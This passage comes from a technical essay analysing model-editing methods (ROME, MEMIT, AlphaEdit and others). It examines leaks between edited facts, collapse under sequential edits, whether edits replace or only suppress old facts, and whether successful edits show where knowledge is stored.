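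In the first layer of GPT-J, some overlaps were almost total, with a $p$ of 1.00 between Vladimir Mayakovsky, the poet, and Vladimir Bukovsky, the dissident. When Hu and colleagues edited that layer to make French Mayakovsky's native language, the model also gave French as Bukovsky's. They suggest that the model treats the two facts as closely related, and note with surprise that "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also have a $p$ of 1.00. There may be a simpler explanation. GPT-J runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so the input to its first MLP depends only on the current token, and the two names in each pair probably end in the same token. If so, the two subjects have the same key, and no change to $W$ can give them different values. ROME avoids this by editing a middle layer, where attention has already brought in information from the rest of the name.

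A leak too small to change the model's answer leaves the table entry unchanged, but the leaks from many edits may add up.

### When fact edits behave like hard interventions

If we fix $C$ and the values in advance, we can check whether ROME edits satisfy both laws of an intervention algebra. Later edits to a target should override earlier ones, and edits to different targets should commute.

Suppose we set the value for $k_*$ to $v$ and later to $v'$. After the first edit, $Wk_* = v$ exactly, so the second adds an update proportional to $v' - v$. The two updates sum to the update that the second edit alone would have made to the original matrix, so the first edit has no effect on the final matrix. ROME satisfies this law because it computes the residual $v_* - Wk_*$ from the current matrix.

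Edits to two keys commute when $k_1^\top C^{-1}k_2 = 0$, because neither edit then changes the output for the other key. Both residuals are therefore the same in either order, and the updates add. If a set of keys is pairwise orthogonal in this sense, edits to them act like hard interventions on separate table entries, although each edit intervenes on the same matrix.

In the two-input memory, we can set both facts to −1 and compare the orders:

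| C | Order | Final matrix | Output for k₁ | Output for k₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | k₁, then k₂ | (−1.72, 0.04) | −1.72 | −1 |
| I | k₂, then k₁ | (−1, −0.92) | −1 | −1.336 |
| k₁k₁ᵀ + k₂k₂ᵀ | either | (−1, −0.5) | −1 | −1 |

With $C = I$, the fact edited last is always correct and the other has drifted. Including both keys in $C$ prevents this here because two independent keys can be made orthogonal in two dimensions. A real network stores more facts than its keys have dimensions, so no choice of $C$ can make all the keys orthogonal.

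Overriding can also undo an edit we want to keep. If we move the Eiffel Tower to Rome and then change its height, both edits use the same key, and the second replaces the value that the first installed. The objective for the second value doesn't require the model to keep answering "Rome". Edits therefore override one another by row of the table, whereas the intended algebra has one target per cell.

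### MEMIT: solving for many facts at once

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which inserts thousands of facts in one batch. It puts the new keys into a matrix $K_1$ and their residuals, $v_i - Wk_i$, into a matrix $R$, and adds

$$\Delta W = R K_1^\top \big(C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top\big)^{-1}$$

where $C_0$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over sampled text multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, typically 15,000. The term $K_1K_1^\top$ accounts for the overlaps among the new keys, so the edits no longer spoil one another as they do in the $C = I$ rows of the last table.

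MEMIT drops ROME's exact constraint and balances the new facts against the old ones. For a single edit, its update equals ROME's multiplied by $s/(1+s)$, with $s = k_*^\top C_0^{-1}k_*$. This factor shrinks both the leak and the intended change, so a single MEMIT edit doesn't fully override earlier edits. In the two-input memory, with $C_0 = k_1k_1^\top + k_2k_2^\top$, the factor is one half, and the output for $k_1$ goes from 1 to 0 instead of −1. Repeating the edit takes it to −0.5.

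MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J, to keep the change in any one matrix small. It first finds the vector that the residual stream should contain after layer 8, then edits the layers from the bottom up. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the difference between this vector and the current one, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on. MEMIT recomputes the activations after each layer because every edit changes the keys in the layers above. For the same reason, the leak formula is exact only in the lowest edited layer. Spreading the edit doesn't rule out a counterpart, since all six matrices can belong to the mechanism of $A$.

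A MEMIT batch can contain both Michael Jordan's sport and his birthplace, but it is not allowed to contain two answers to the same question, such as two different sports for him. Like ROME, MEMIT computes keys from the subject alone, so the sport and birthplace edits share a key but require different values. Least squares cannot fit both values, so it returns something close to their average.

After MEMIT was used to edit 10,000 facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, into GPT-J, the model answered 96.7% of the edited questions correctly. When Meng and colleagues instead applied ROME 10,000 times in a row, the model answered 21.0% correctly, less than the 26.4% it managed before editing. Accuracy on unrelated questions was 27.0% before editing, 26.6% after MEMIT and 0.9% after ROME. According to the ROME paper, these unrelated questions are too remote from the edited facts to be a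 sensitive test, so the 26.6% is only weak evidence that MEMIT spared nearby facts. The drop to 0.9% clearly shows that ROME damaged facts it was not meant to edit.

### AlphaEdit: moving the leak out of the way

In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) try to stop edits from affecting preserved facts at all. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts and find the directions in key space that are orthogonal to all of those keys, called the null space. A matrix $P$ projects any vector onto these directions. Replacing an update $\Delta W$ with $\Delta W P$ then leaves the output unchanged for every preserved key, because $P$ sends all of those keys to zero.

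For a single edit, AlphaEdit's update changes the output for another key $k$ by

$$\frac{k_*^\top P k}{1 + k_*^\top P k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

The 1 in the denominator comes from a penalty on large updates. AlphaEdit uses $P$ where ROME uses $C^{-1}$, which restricts the update to directions that stored keys don't use at all, whereas ROME only favours directions they seldom use.

Suppose we preserve only $k_2$ in the two-input memory. The null space is then the line through (0.8, −0.6), and without the size penalty the edited matrix is (−1, 2.5), the same as ROME's with the better $C$. The output for the key (0, 1) again changes from 1 to 2.5. If we preserve (0, 1) as well, the two keys span the plane, so the null space contains only the zero vector and no edit is possible.

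Real networks are close to that second case, because few directions go entirely unused. Fang and colleagues therefore count a direction as unused if its eigenvalue in $K_0K_0^\top$, where $K_0$ holds the preserved keys, is at most 0.01. This makes the protection approximate even for the sampled facts. After 2,000 edits to LLaMA3 with 8 billion parameters, they report these CounterFact scores, in percent:

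| Editor | Edited statements | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

AlphaEdit does much better than the other two, but its score on neighbouring subjects still falls by more than 21 points. This drop is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's abstract that outputs about preserved knowledge stay unchanged, unless most of the neighbours were outside the preserved sample.

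### Many edits in sequence

After a series of ROME edits, the error in the value for an earlier fact $j$ is the sum of all later leaks:

$$\sum_{i > j} p(k_i, k_j)\,\delta_i$$

where $\delta_i$ is the residual that edit $i$ had to remove. The oldest edits collect the most leaks, and facts from training collect all of them. Hu and colleagues conclude that the interference grows linearly with the number of edits. That is the worst case. They also found that $p$ averages about zero, and leaks with independent signs would partly cancel, so their sum would grow only with the square root of the number of edits.

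*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies ROME up to 100 times to a model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. About 99% of the edits still held at the end, but the score on unrelated examples fell from 100% after one edit to about 67% after ten, and was about 73% after 100.

Editing can fail over longer sequences. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 10,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, one at a time. MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 edits, where Fang and colleagues had stopped, and the model lost general language ability. When Liu and colleagues applied all 10,000 edits as one batch, the edits worked and the model kept its abilities.

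This comparison weakens Hu and colleagues' claim that overlap between keys is the fundamental reason repeated editing fails. Editing the same subjects in a batch involves much the same overlaps but does not cause this failure. The damage seems to occur only when keys overlap and the method solves for each edit without properly accounting for the others.

Liu and colleagues prove upper bounds consistent with this account. If keys and residuals stay bounded, the norm of the weights grows at most linearly with the number of edits when a method ignores earlier edits, at most logarithmically when it protects their keys, and stays below a constant when every step reproduces the batch solution. In practice, the weights can grow explosively just before a collapse, because larger weights produce larger keys and residuals, and the bounds then no longer apply.

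They also give an update rule that reproduces the batch solution exactly after each new edit, provided that the keys and residuals stay fixed and edits in one layer don't affect those in another. The order of the edits then doesn't matter, even if their keys overlap, because the batch solution depends only on sums over all requests. However, a new edit doesn't overwrite an earlier edit to the same fact. If a country elects a new president twice, both requests stay in the sums, and the memory returns a compromise between the two values unless someone removes the older request. With ROME, a new edit always overwrites the earlier one, but the order of edits usually matters.

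With this rule, Qwen3-8B still gave 91.3% of the edited CounterFact answers after 10,000 edits, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 70.5%, compared with 72.5% after 1,000 edits. But only 49.0% of paraphrases produced the new answer. The locality score, which is meant to show whether answers to unrelated prompts stay the same, was 11.3% after 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000, even though the model still did well on MMLU. Liu and colleagues list no score for the unedited model alongside these, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall the edits caused.

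Other work from 2026 also finds that long sequences of edits damage the model, but differs on how far better methods can delay the damage. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) reports that performance is stable at first, then collapses after the tenth round of edits as the dominant directions of the weight matrix degrade. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the main directions of the model's hidden representations also drift as edits accumulate, and that those with low variance drift fastest. ROME and AlphaEdit put most of an update in low-variance directions, so an estimate of $C$ or $P$ from the original model may become outdated in the directions that matter most.

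*BetaEdit* (2026) reports more optimistic results. It applies a null-space constraint to the keys of earlier edits, and every editor it tested with this addition reportedly kept working through 10,000 edits on GPT-J and LLaMA3. Such claims need independent tests. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) proposes a method, MOSE, to remedy the decline of earlier editors over 4,000 edits. When *ManiEdit* tested MOSE on longer passages, increasing the number of sequential edits from 500 to 1,000 lowered its score on a measure of overlap with the correct text by more than 11 points.

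Some researchers avoid the leak by leaving the model's weights unchanged. *SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) trains small corrections in a separate network that approximates the MLPs with sparse features. It adds a correction to the residual stream only if the features active on a prompt overlap enough with those recorded during the edit. A rank-one edit has no such threshold. The paper reports stable general abilities after 3,000 edits. However, the old fact remains in the weights, and the model returns to it whenever the overlap falls below the threshold.

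## Whether the old fact is replaced or only suppressed

After a successful ROME edit, the model outputs "Rome", but the rest of the network keeps its original weights and may still contain the old answer. Two high-level models describe what could have happened.

In the replacement model, the mechanism of the attribute $A$ looks up a table that differs from the old table $T$ in a single cell. In the override model, the network still looks up the old table, and an extra variable $G$, a gate, determines whether the result is used:

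$$B = T[S, R], \qquad A = \begin{cases} \text{Rome} & \text{if } G = 1 \\ B & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$G$ can depend on the whole prompt, including context unrelated to the subject or the relation. If $G$ equals 1 exactly when the prompt asks for the tower's city, both models give the same $A$ for every prompt. They differ if $G$ also responds to something else, if another part of the network reads $B$, or if a researcher sets $B$ or $G$ directly.

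| Test | Replacement | Override |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | "Rome" for every wording that translates to the edited cell | "Rome" only for wordings that set G to 1 |
| Reversed questions | no change | no change |
| Multi-step questions | later steps use Rome | later steps use Paris if they read B |
| Adversarial contexts | no more effect than on an unedited fact | Paris returns when the context sets G to 0 |
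| Attempts to undo the edit | someone has to supply "Paris" again | disabling G restores Paris |

Reversed questions don't help us tell whether the old fact was replaced or suppressed, because they read other cells, which stay the same in both cases. Undoing an edit is informative only if the method has no access to the old answer or the old weights. For example, subtracting a stored update restores the old answer, Paris, whether the edit replaced the fact or suppressed it.

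### One mask for many edits

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to undo edits without being told the original facts. They trained a mask $K$, a matrix of zeros and ones with the same shape as the edited matrix $\hat W$. Multiplying the two entry by entry, $\hat W \odot K$, sets some weights to zero and leaves the others at their edited values.

The mask is trained to make the old answer clearly more likely than the new one, to remove at most 10% of the weights, and to keep the model's output probabilities close to those of the unedited model. During training the entries of $K$ range between 0 and 1, and a threshold then turns them into zeros and ones. Each training example uses the matrix from a different edit, but all share one mask, so the mask can't be tailored to reverse a particular edit.

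For ROME, Holmov and colleagues trained on 3,000 separate edits from CounterFact and tested on 1,700 others with the same ten relations. For MEMIT, they trained on one batch of 1,000 edits and tested on another, masking only the last of the edited layers. Before masking, the edited models preferred the old answer in at most 7.2% of cases. The results for unseen edits were:

| Editor | Model | Share of layer's weights removed | Old answer preferred | Same top prediction as unedited model |
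|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME | LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 (7B) | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT | LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 (7B) | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

On ROME edits with ten relations that weren't in the training set, the mask still restored the preference for the old answer in 77% of cases on GPT-2 XL and 59% on LLaMA-3.2.

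The mask was made without using the old answers in the test set, so the information must have survived in the edited networks. This rules out the strongest version of replacement, in which the edit destroys the old entry. But recoverable information isn't enough to establish the override model, in which the network still computes a variable $B$. Masking is a second weight change, and the masked network's mechanisms differ from the edited network's. ROME adds a term to $W$, so $W$ is still part of the sum, and damaging the added term can bring back something close to the old output. In the edited network itself, the old value $Wk_*$ need not appear as an activation anywhere.

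### The role given to attention

Holmov and colleagues think the network still computes the old answer, and that edits override it through "overattention". On their account, the edited layer writes an unusually strong signal into the residual stream, later attention layers pick up too much of it, and the old fact doesn't reach the output. To test this, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate vector, and measured how much each layer adds to an answer's score.

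In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's contribution rose from 0.13 to 4.55, and the contributions of later attention layers also rose sharply. In LLaMA-3.2, the edited layer's contribution changed little, but attention contributions at layers 19 to 21 changed greatly. The later MLPs followed broadly similar curves for old and new facts. The mask removed the rise in attention contributions and left most MLP contributions nearly unchanged.

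These measurements don't quite show that the model attends more to the subject, because an attention head's output can grow while its attention weights stay the same. The head multiplies vectors from earlier positions by those weights and adds them up, so its output grows if an edit makes the vector at "Tower" stronger. We should expect a strong signal because ROME chooses the new value to make the new answer probable. On GPT-2 XL, the mean probability was 0.87 for new answers after editing, compared with 0.045 for old answers before editing. Similar MLP curves also don't show that those layers still retrieve the old fact.

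In another experiment, Holmov and colleagues kept the mask active while ROME made its edits, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. Their conclusion that edits need the masked weights is too strong, since more than a third of the edits still worked. They also compared the result with unmasked editing rather than with a random mask of the same size, so part of the drop could come from removing a tenth of the layer.

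### Which components support each answer

Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, compared edited and unedited models component by component. For an attention or MLP output $c$ that the network adds to a residual stream $h$, the contribution to an answer $y$ is

$$C(y) = \log p(y \mid h + c) - \log p(y \mid h)$$

where the probabilities come from applying the final output step to each vector. A component that raises the probability of "Rome" from 0.1 to 0.2 contributes $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Cao and colleagues subtracted each component's contribution in the original model from its contribution in the edited one, for both the old and the new answer. They did this on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B, with about 50 successful and 50 failed edits per method.

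They studied fine-tuning, ROME, MEMIT and in-context editing, which puts the new fact and some worked examples into the prompt. Successful edits looked similar under all four methods. Attention in the middle and late layers provided most of the added support for the new answer, while attention and MLPs in the middle layers together reduced support for the old one. MLPs added little support for the new answer in GPT-2 XL and a modest amount in LLaMA2-7B.

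In-context editing leaves every weight unchanged, so the old fact is still stored. ROME produces a similar pattern, which is therefore compatible with an override, but replacing the old entry could also produce it. Cao and colleagues measured contributions at the last token of the prompt, whereas ROME changes the MLP output at the subject. When the subject comes earlier in the prompt, only attention can carry the change to the last token, so the change shows up as attention's contribution whether the edit replaced the old entry or overrode it.

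Their behavioural tests separate the methods more clearly. After the edited model had given its new answer, one prompt objected that this couldn't be right and another went further and stated the old fact. These are the percentages of correct new answers for 120 CounterFact edits to LLaMA2-7B:

| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Doubt | Doubt plus old fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 45 | 43 | 1 | 66 |
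| ROME | 100 | 81 | 3 | 41 |
| MEMIT | 100 | 83 | 12 | 54 |
| In-context editing | 100 | 89 | 0 | 5 |
| MEGA | 99 | 91 | 100 | 97 |

ROME and MEMIT edits usually survive a paraphrase but often fail when the prompt challenges them. This looks like a gate that responds to context. However, the exact wording matters, because ROME did better on the prompt that stated the old fact than on the milder one, while on GPT-2 XL it did better on the milder one (36% against 7%). A model might also abandon an unedited fact when challenged in the same way.

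MEGA, Cao and colleagues' own method, leaves the weights alone and shifts activations only when a separate detector finds that the prompt concerns the edited fact. It therefore overrides the old fact by design, yet it gets the best scores on paraphrases and both kinds of doubt. Since a method with a good enough detector can pass these tests without replacing the old fact, a high score isn't evidence of replacement, though a low score can be evidence against it.

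### Prompts that bring back the old answer

In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to ordinary prompts but returns to the old one after certain prefixes. They tried three kinds of prefix: a short Wikipedia summary about the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question containing the old fact. In their example, an edited model names Donald Trump as president but reverts to Joe Biden when the prompt begins with a question about whether Biden is the president.

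When edited with AlphaEdit, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct reverted in 73% of cases after the Wikipedia summary, 68% after repetition and 35% after the question. With ROME, the figures were 55%, 62% and 38%. Xie and colleagues built the test set from prompts that had already made a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or a third editor revert, so these figures don't estimate how often edits fail in general.

They also traced where the old answer enters by comparing runs with and without the prefix. The prefix weakened the new answer at the subject's last token in the early layers, but the old answer still ranked below the new one there. The old answer appeared later, at the end of the prompt, where some attention heads added it. Switching off those heads in a ROME-edited LLaMA3-8B-Instruct lowered the old answer's probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new answer's from 16% to 21%.

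The heads therefore help cause the reversion, but they may be copying from the prefix, which contains or describes the old answer. If we repeated "Rome" to an unedited model before asking about the Eiffel Tower and it answered "Rome", we wouldn't conclude that an old entry for Rome had survived in its weights. Reversion supports the override model only to the extent that it exceeds this ordinary effect of context.

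A recovery method that doesn't mention the answer avoids this problem. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) trained one prefix on a set of edited facts and then put it in front of prompts about other edited facts. The prefix recovered most of the old answers across five editing methods. Unlike Holmov and colleagues' mask, it doesn't change the edited network's weights, so the network must still be able to produce those answers.

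This is the strongest evidence here against a clean replacement, with two qualifications. First, the most effective prefix consists of trained vectors that no text would produce, so an alignment built on ordinary prompts doesn't cover it. However, Baser and colleagues also recovered many facts with a prefix of real tokens. Second, the same approach improved recall in unedited models, so the prefix may make weakly stored facts easier to retrieve in general rather than turn off a gate that the edit installed.

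Other methods recover old facts by changing the weights again. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) describes an earlier method that undoes all edits together by discarding the dominant directions of the edited matrices. The paper itself studies how to undo chosen edits while keeping the rest. Like the mask, this kind of reversal is better evidence of what the weights contain than of what the edited network computes.

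### Whether later steps use the new fact

If a model is edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it should also name the Tiber as the river that flows through the tower's city. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) called such consequences ripple effects and introduced a benchmark for them, RippleEdits. The paper found that prominent editing methods often failed to change related facts consistently.

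The problem persists in newer tests. On 120 RippleEdits cases, Cao and colleagues found that ROME installed 96% of the edits in GPT-2 XL and 99% in LLaMA2-7B. But the models correctly answered only 22% and 20% of the questions that required another fact about the new object, such as the profession of someone's new sibling.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, investigated what goes wrong between the two steps. For example, fine-tuning teaches a model that a person is a citizen of Japan, and the model is then asked for the head of state of the country she is a citizen of. The country is the bridge between the two facts. On 213 such questions, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B recalled the new fact at least 97% of the time but answered only 30% of the questions.

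Shi then compared the activations at the bridge with those the unedited model produces when it processes the old or new entity's name. In Qwen2.5-7B, at the layer where the second step finishes reading the bridge, the activations were closer to the new entity in 23% of questions before fine-tuning and 38% after. The model had learned to output "Japan", but the next step usually still received activations closer to those for the old country.

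To check that this caused the errors, Shi replaced the bridge activation with the one for the new entity and changed nothing else. Accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions rose from between 21% and 28% to about 55% on Qwen2.5-7B, with smaller gains on the other two models. When Shi used the activation for the old entity or an unrelated one instead, accuracy was at most 20%.

In the high-level model, the attribute is used for both the answer and the next lookup. Fine-tuning mostly changed the value that reached the answer, as an override near the output would. This is better evidence of an override than a wrong two-step answer alone, because the intervention shows that the second step still works when it gets the right input.

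Shi got a different result by adding a training term that pulls the bridge activation towards the new entity while holding it in place for other subjects. Accuracy on the two-step questions rose to 71%, 62% and 63% on the three models, compared with 54%, 51% and 52% for the unedited models on the original facts. For later steps, the weight change then behaves much more like a replacement, although the old fact could still survive elsewhere.

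### Whether the table was too tidy before the edit

A defender of editing could reply that the table of facts never described the unedited network. If the network stored "the river in the Eiffel Tower's city" separately from the tower's location, changing the location should not change the river. The edit would then have replaced one entry correctly, and we would have been wrong to assume that the network derived the river from the tower's location.

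The baseline supports part of this reply, since Shi's unedited models answered only about half of the two-step questions correctly. We shouldn't expect an edit to propagate through the other half. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) similarly traces ripple effects mainly to correlations in the model's internal representations, which differ from the way people organise the same knowledge.

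Some evidence also suggests that networks look up facts in more than one place. For example, a researcher might edit the fact of who Prince's sibling is, then ask the model for the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, which Prince founded. The prompt never contains Prince's name, so the early layers may not produce the key that ROME edited. Cao and colleagues found that after ROME edits, GPT-2 XL answered none of these questions correctly and LLaMA2-7B answered 4% correctly. *ACE* (2025) discusses earlier work in which editing deeper MLP layers improved answers about subjects that the prompt only implies.

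Layer order can cause a similar failure. According to *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026), two-step reasoning breaks when the network stores the second fact in earlier layers than the first, since information can't travel back to those layers. Writing the edited fact into several layers raised accuracy on two-step questions by 15.5 percentage points, a relative gain of 96%, but made the edits somewhat less specific and the text somewhat less natural. If a network stores several copies of a fact, editing one does replace that copy, but this is a smaller replacement than intended.

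The reply doesn't explain all the failures. When Shi counted only the two-step questions that the unedited model had answered correctly, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B still got just 37% right. Some of those original successes could have come from separately stored answers. But inserting the new entity at the bridge produced the right new answer for over half of all the questions on Qwen2.5-7B, so in many cases the second step does use the bridge entity, and fine-tuning failed to pass the new fact to it.

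An edit's failure to carry over to related questions counts against replacement only if the unedited network answered those questions consistently with the old fact. This matters most for reversed questions, where Meng and colleagues count the reverse statement as a separate fact, which already assumes that the network stores the two statements separately.

### When the facts share one structure

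A table can also mislead by treating facts as separate when the network computes them together. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) built a clear example of this in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*. They arranged 2,048 entities in a circle, in three different random orders. For each order, eight relations link each entity to those one to four steps away in either direction. A small two-layer transformer learned the resulting 24 relations from random walks through these facts.

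The model recalled 94% to 99% of the facts, depending on the order, and answered 79% to 94% of questions that combined relations in ways absent from its training data. Its internal representations of the entities formed rings that matched the circular orders. It had apparently learned something closer to "find the position and move three steps" than a list of separate facts.

Nishi and colleagues then used ROME to change one fact at a time, moving the answer between one and four places along the circle. To measure the effect on the representations, they computed the distances between all pairs of entities before and after the edit, $D_\varnothing$ and $D_*$, and compared them:

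$$R = \frac{\lVert D_* - D_\varnothing \rVert_F}{\lVert D_\varnothing \rVert_F}$$

The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The figures below are averages for one of the orders that the edit was supposed to leave unchanged.

| Places moved | Change in recall (percentage points) | R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.9 | 1.80 |
| 2 | −66.7 | 20.84 |
| 3 | −75.5 | 25.32 |
| 4 | −75.4 | 27.28 |

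Edits that moved the answer by two or more places destroyed most of the model's knowledge, including knowledge of a different circular order. Even edits that corrected a mistake lowered recall by about 22 points on average. Among these corrective edits, greater distortion correlated with a larger loss of accuracy ($r^2$ = 0.905). Nishi and colleagues call the effect representation shattering.

An $R$ above 20 means that the distances between entities changed by more than 20 times their original size. This can happen only if the entities end up much further apart, so the edits probably disrupted the small network in a crude way as well as bending the ring. The effect was milder in a larger model. Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to make 36 false edits to the order of the months in Llama 3 8B Instruct. As the edits moved the answers further, the ring of months became more distorted and the model's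 score on a general reasoning test gradually fell.

Neither the replacement model nor the override model predicts this damage, since both leave the other cells unchanged. The intended edit would change one cell in a table, but the small transformer had learned a rule for moving around a circle, which has no separate cell to change. If an entity's position determines all eight of its neighbours, no single position gives it a new neighbour one step away while preserving the other seven.

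## Whether a successful edit shows where a mechanism lies

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find the layer where GPT-2 XL seemed to hold its facts, and editing that layer changed the facts the model produced. This success does not necessarily confirm that the mechanism producing those facts was in that layer.

A successful edit might support any of three claims. The weakest is that changing the weights at this place is sufficient to change the answer. A stronger claim is that the unedited network normally computes the answer there. One could also claim that the edit replaced a mechanism of the high-level model and left the others alone. A tiny network from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, shows how these claims come apart. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden values and then into an output:

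$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

The signal passes through $h_3$. The output ignores $h_1$, and $h_2$ is always 0. Suppose we want the network to return $-x$ instead. Two different edits to the output weights achieve this:

| Output weights | Output for input x | Output for x = 1 with h₃ set to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, (0, 2, 1) | x | 5 |
| Edit at h₃, (0, 2, −1) | −x | −5 |
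| Edit at h₁, (−2, 2, 1) | −x | 3 |

Both edits succeed on every input, even though $h_1$ had no effect on the output before it was edited. The edit at $h_1$ also leaves the original copying through $h_3$ in place. In a high-level model where $V$ copies the input $X$ and $Y$ copies $V$, with $V$ aligned to $h_3$, the edit at $h_3$ replaces the mechanism of $Y$ with $-V$. The edit at $h_1$ replaces it with $V - 2X$, which requires a new arrow from $X$ to $Y$. The outputs of the two edited networks differ only when $h_3$ is set by hand.

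### How causal tracing picks a layer

Causal tracing runs the model three times. The first run records the activations for an ordinary prompt, such as one that asks for the Space Needle's city. The second adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which usually destroys the answer. The third keeps the noise but restores the activation at one token and layer to its recorded value, then computes everything downstream. The tracing effect is the probability that this restores to the true answer $o$:

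$$P(o \mid \text{noised subject, restored activation}) - P(o \mid \text{noised subject})$$

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. In practice, researchers restore several adjacent layers at once, which produces larger effects. Averaged over many facts, the effects of MLP outputs are largest in the early to middle layers, which is why ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default.

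A large tracing effect shows that the restored activations carry enough information to bring back the answer, but not that the weights of that layer produced the information, because an MLP's output also depends on its input from lower layers.

### Tracing effects and edit success for single facts

Averaging tracing effects over facts can hide large differences between them. Hase and colleagues traced 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly, and for many of them the tracing effect peaked well outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, such as in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If a successful edit must target the layer that stores the fact, ROME should work best on each fact at the layers where that fact's tracing effect is large.

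To test this, Hase and colleagues applied ROME to every fact at nine different layers. They measured success by the rewrite score, the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. They also tried to predict the rewrite score across all layers:

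| Predictor | Variance in rewrite score explained |
|---|---|
| Edited layer | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures partly reflect a ceiling effect. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so there was little variation left for the tracing effect to explain. But the ceiling isn't the full explanation, because for paraphrased prompts the edited layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%. The result also held for 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

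Hase and colleagues then changed the editing task to resemble causal tracing more closely. In the closest match, they trained the model to give the true answer when the subject was noised. The tracing effect helped predict edit success in this task, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points to the explained variance. Knowing where a fact's tracing effect peaked was no more useful for erasing the fact.

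Their explanation is that an edit to one layer can override what the model accumulates over many earlier or later layers. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit this is surprising, since swapping a transformer's layers usually damages it badly, and they leave the hypothesis for others to test. They take causal tracing to measure where activations carry a fact, which is a different question from where to intervene to change it, so they don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong.

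### Optimised edits at random places

Comparing edits at different locations is fair only if the edit at each location is a good one. Wang and Veitch (2025) show how much this matters in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, where the edits target truthfulness rather than a stored fact. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Following an earlier method, they selected the 16 heads whose activations best let a probe distinguish true answers from false ones. They then added a fixed vector, computed from the same activations, to each head's output. This worked much better at the selected heads than at 16 random ones.

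Wang and Veitch then searched for the best edit at each set of heads. If $o$ contains the outputs of all heads in a layer and $W_h$ is the output matrix of head $h$, the edit adds

$$(a \cdot o)\sum_h W_h b_h$$

to the residual stream, with $b_h$ allowed to be nonzero only for the chosen heads. Training $a$ and $b$ to favour truthful answers made the edit at the 16 selected heads about as effective as the same training with all heads available. On its own, this would look like excellent evidence that truthfulness resides in those heads. But optimised edits at 16 random heads were often just as effective. The earlier advantage of the selected heads came mainly from the method of computing the vectors.

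Wang and Veitch tested edits at 24 single heads picked at random. Edits at 5 of them matched the full edit, and none of those 5 heads had a high probe accuracy. This result is a little weaker than it sounds, because the restriction to one head applies to $b$ but not to $a$. The edit writes through that head alone, but its strength can depend on every head in the layer. The location also made some difference, since edits at the other 19 heads did worse. Still, the experiment shows that an edit can work as well as possible at several unrelated places, so such success at one place doesn't establish that the behaviour is located there.

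### How a direction with no normal role can have an effect

Makelov and colleagues offer a mechanism for such results. They study activation patches along a single direction, which are interchange interventions that change one coordinate of an activation. Let $k_A$ and $k_B$ be the keys that enter $W = W_{proj}$ at the subject in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum. Patching from B into A along a direction $v$ of length 1 gives

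$$k_A' = k_A + \big(v \cdot (k_B - k_A)\big)\,v$$

and changes the MLP's output by

$$\big(v \cdot (k_B - k_A)\big)\,Wv$$

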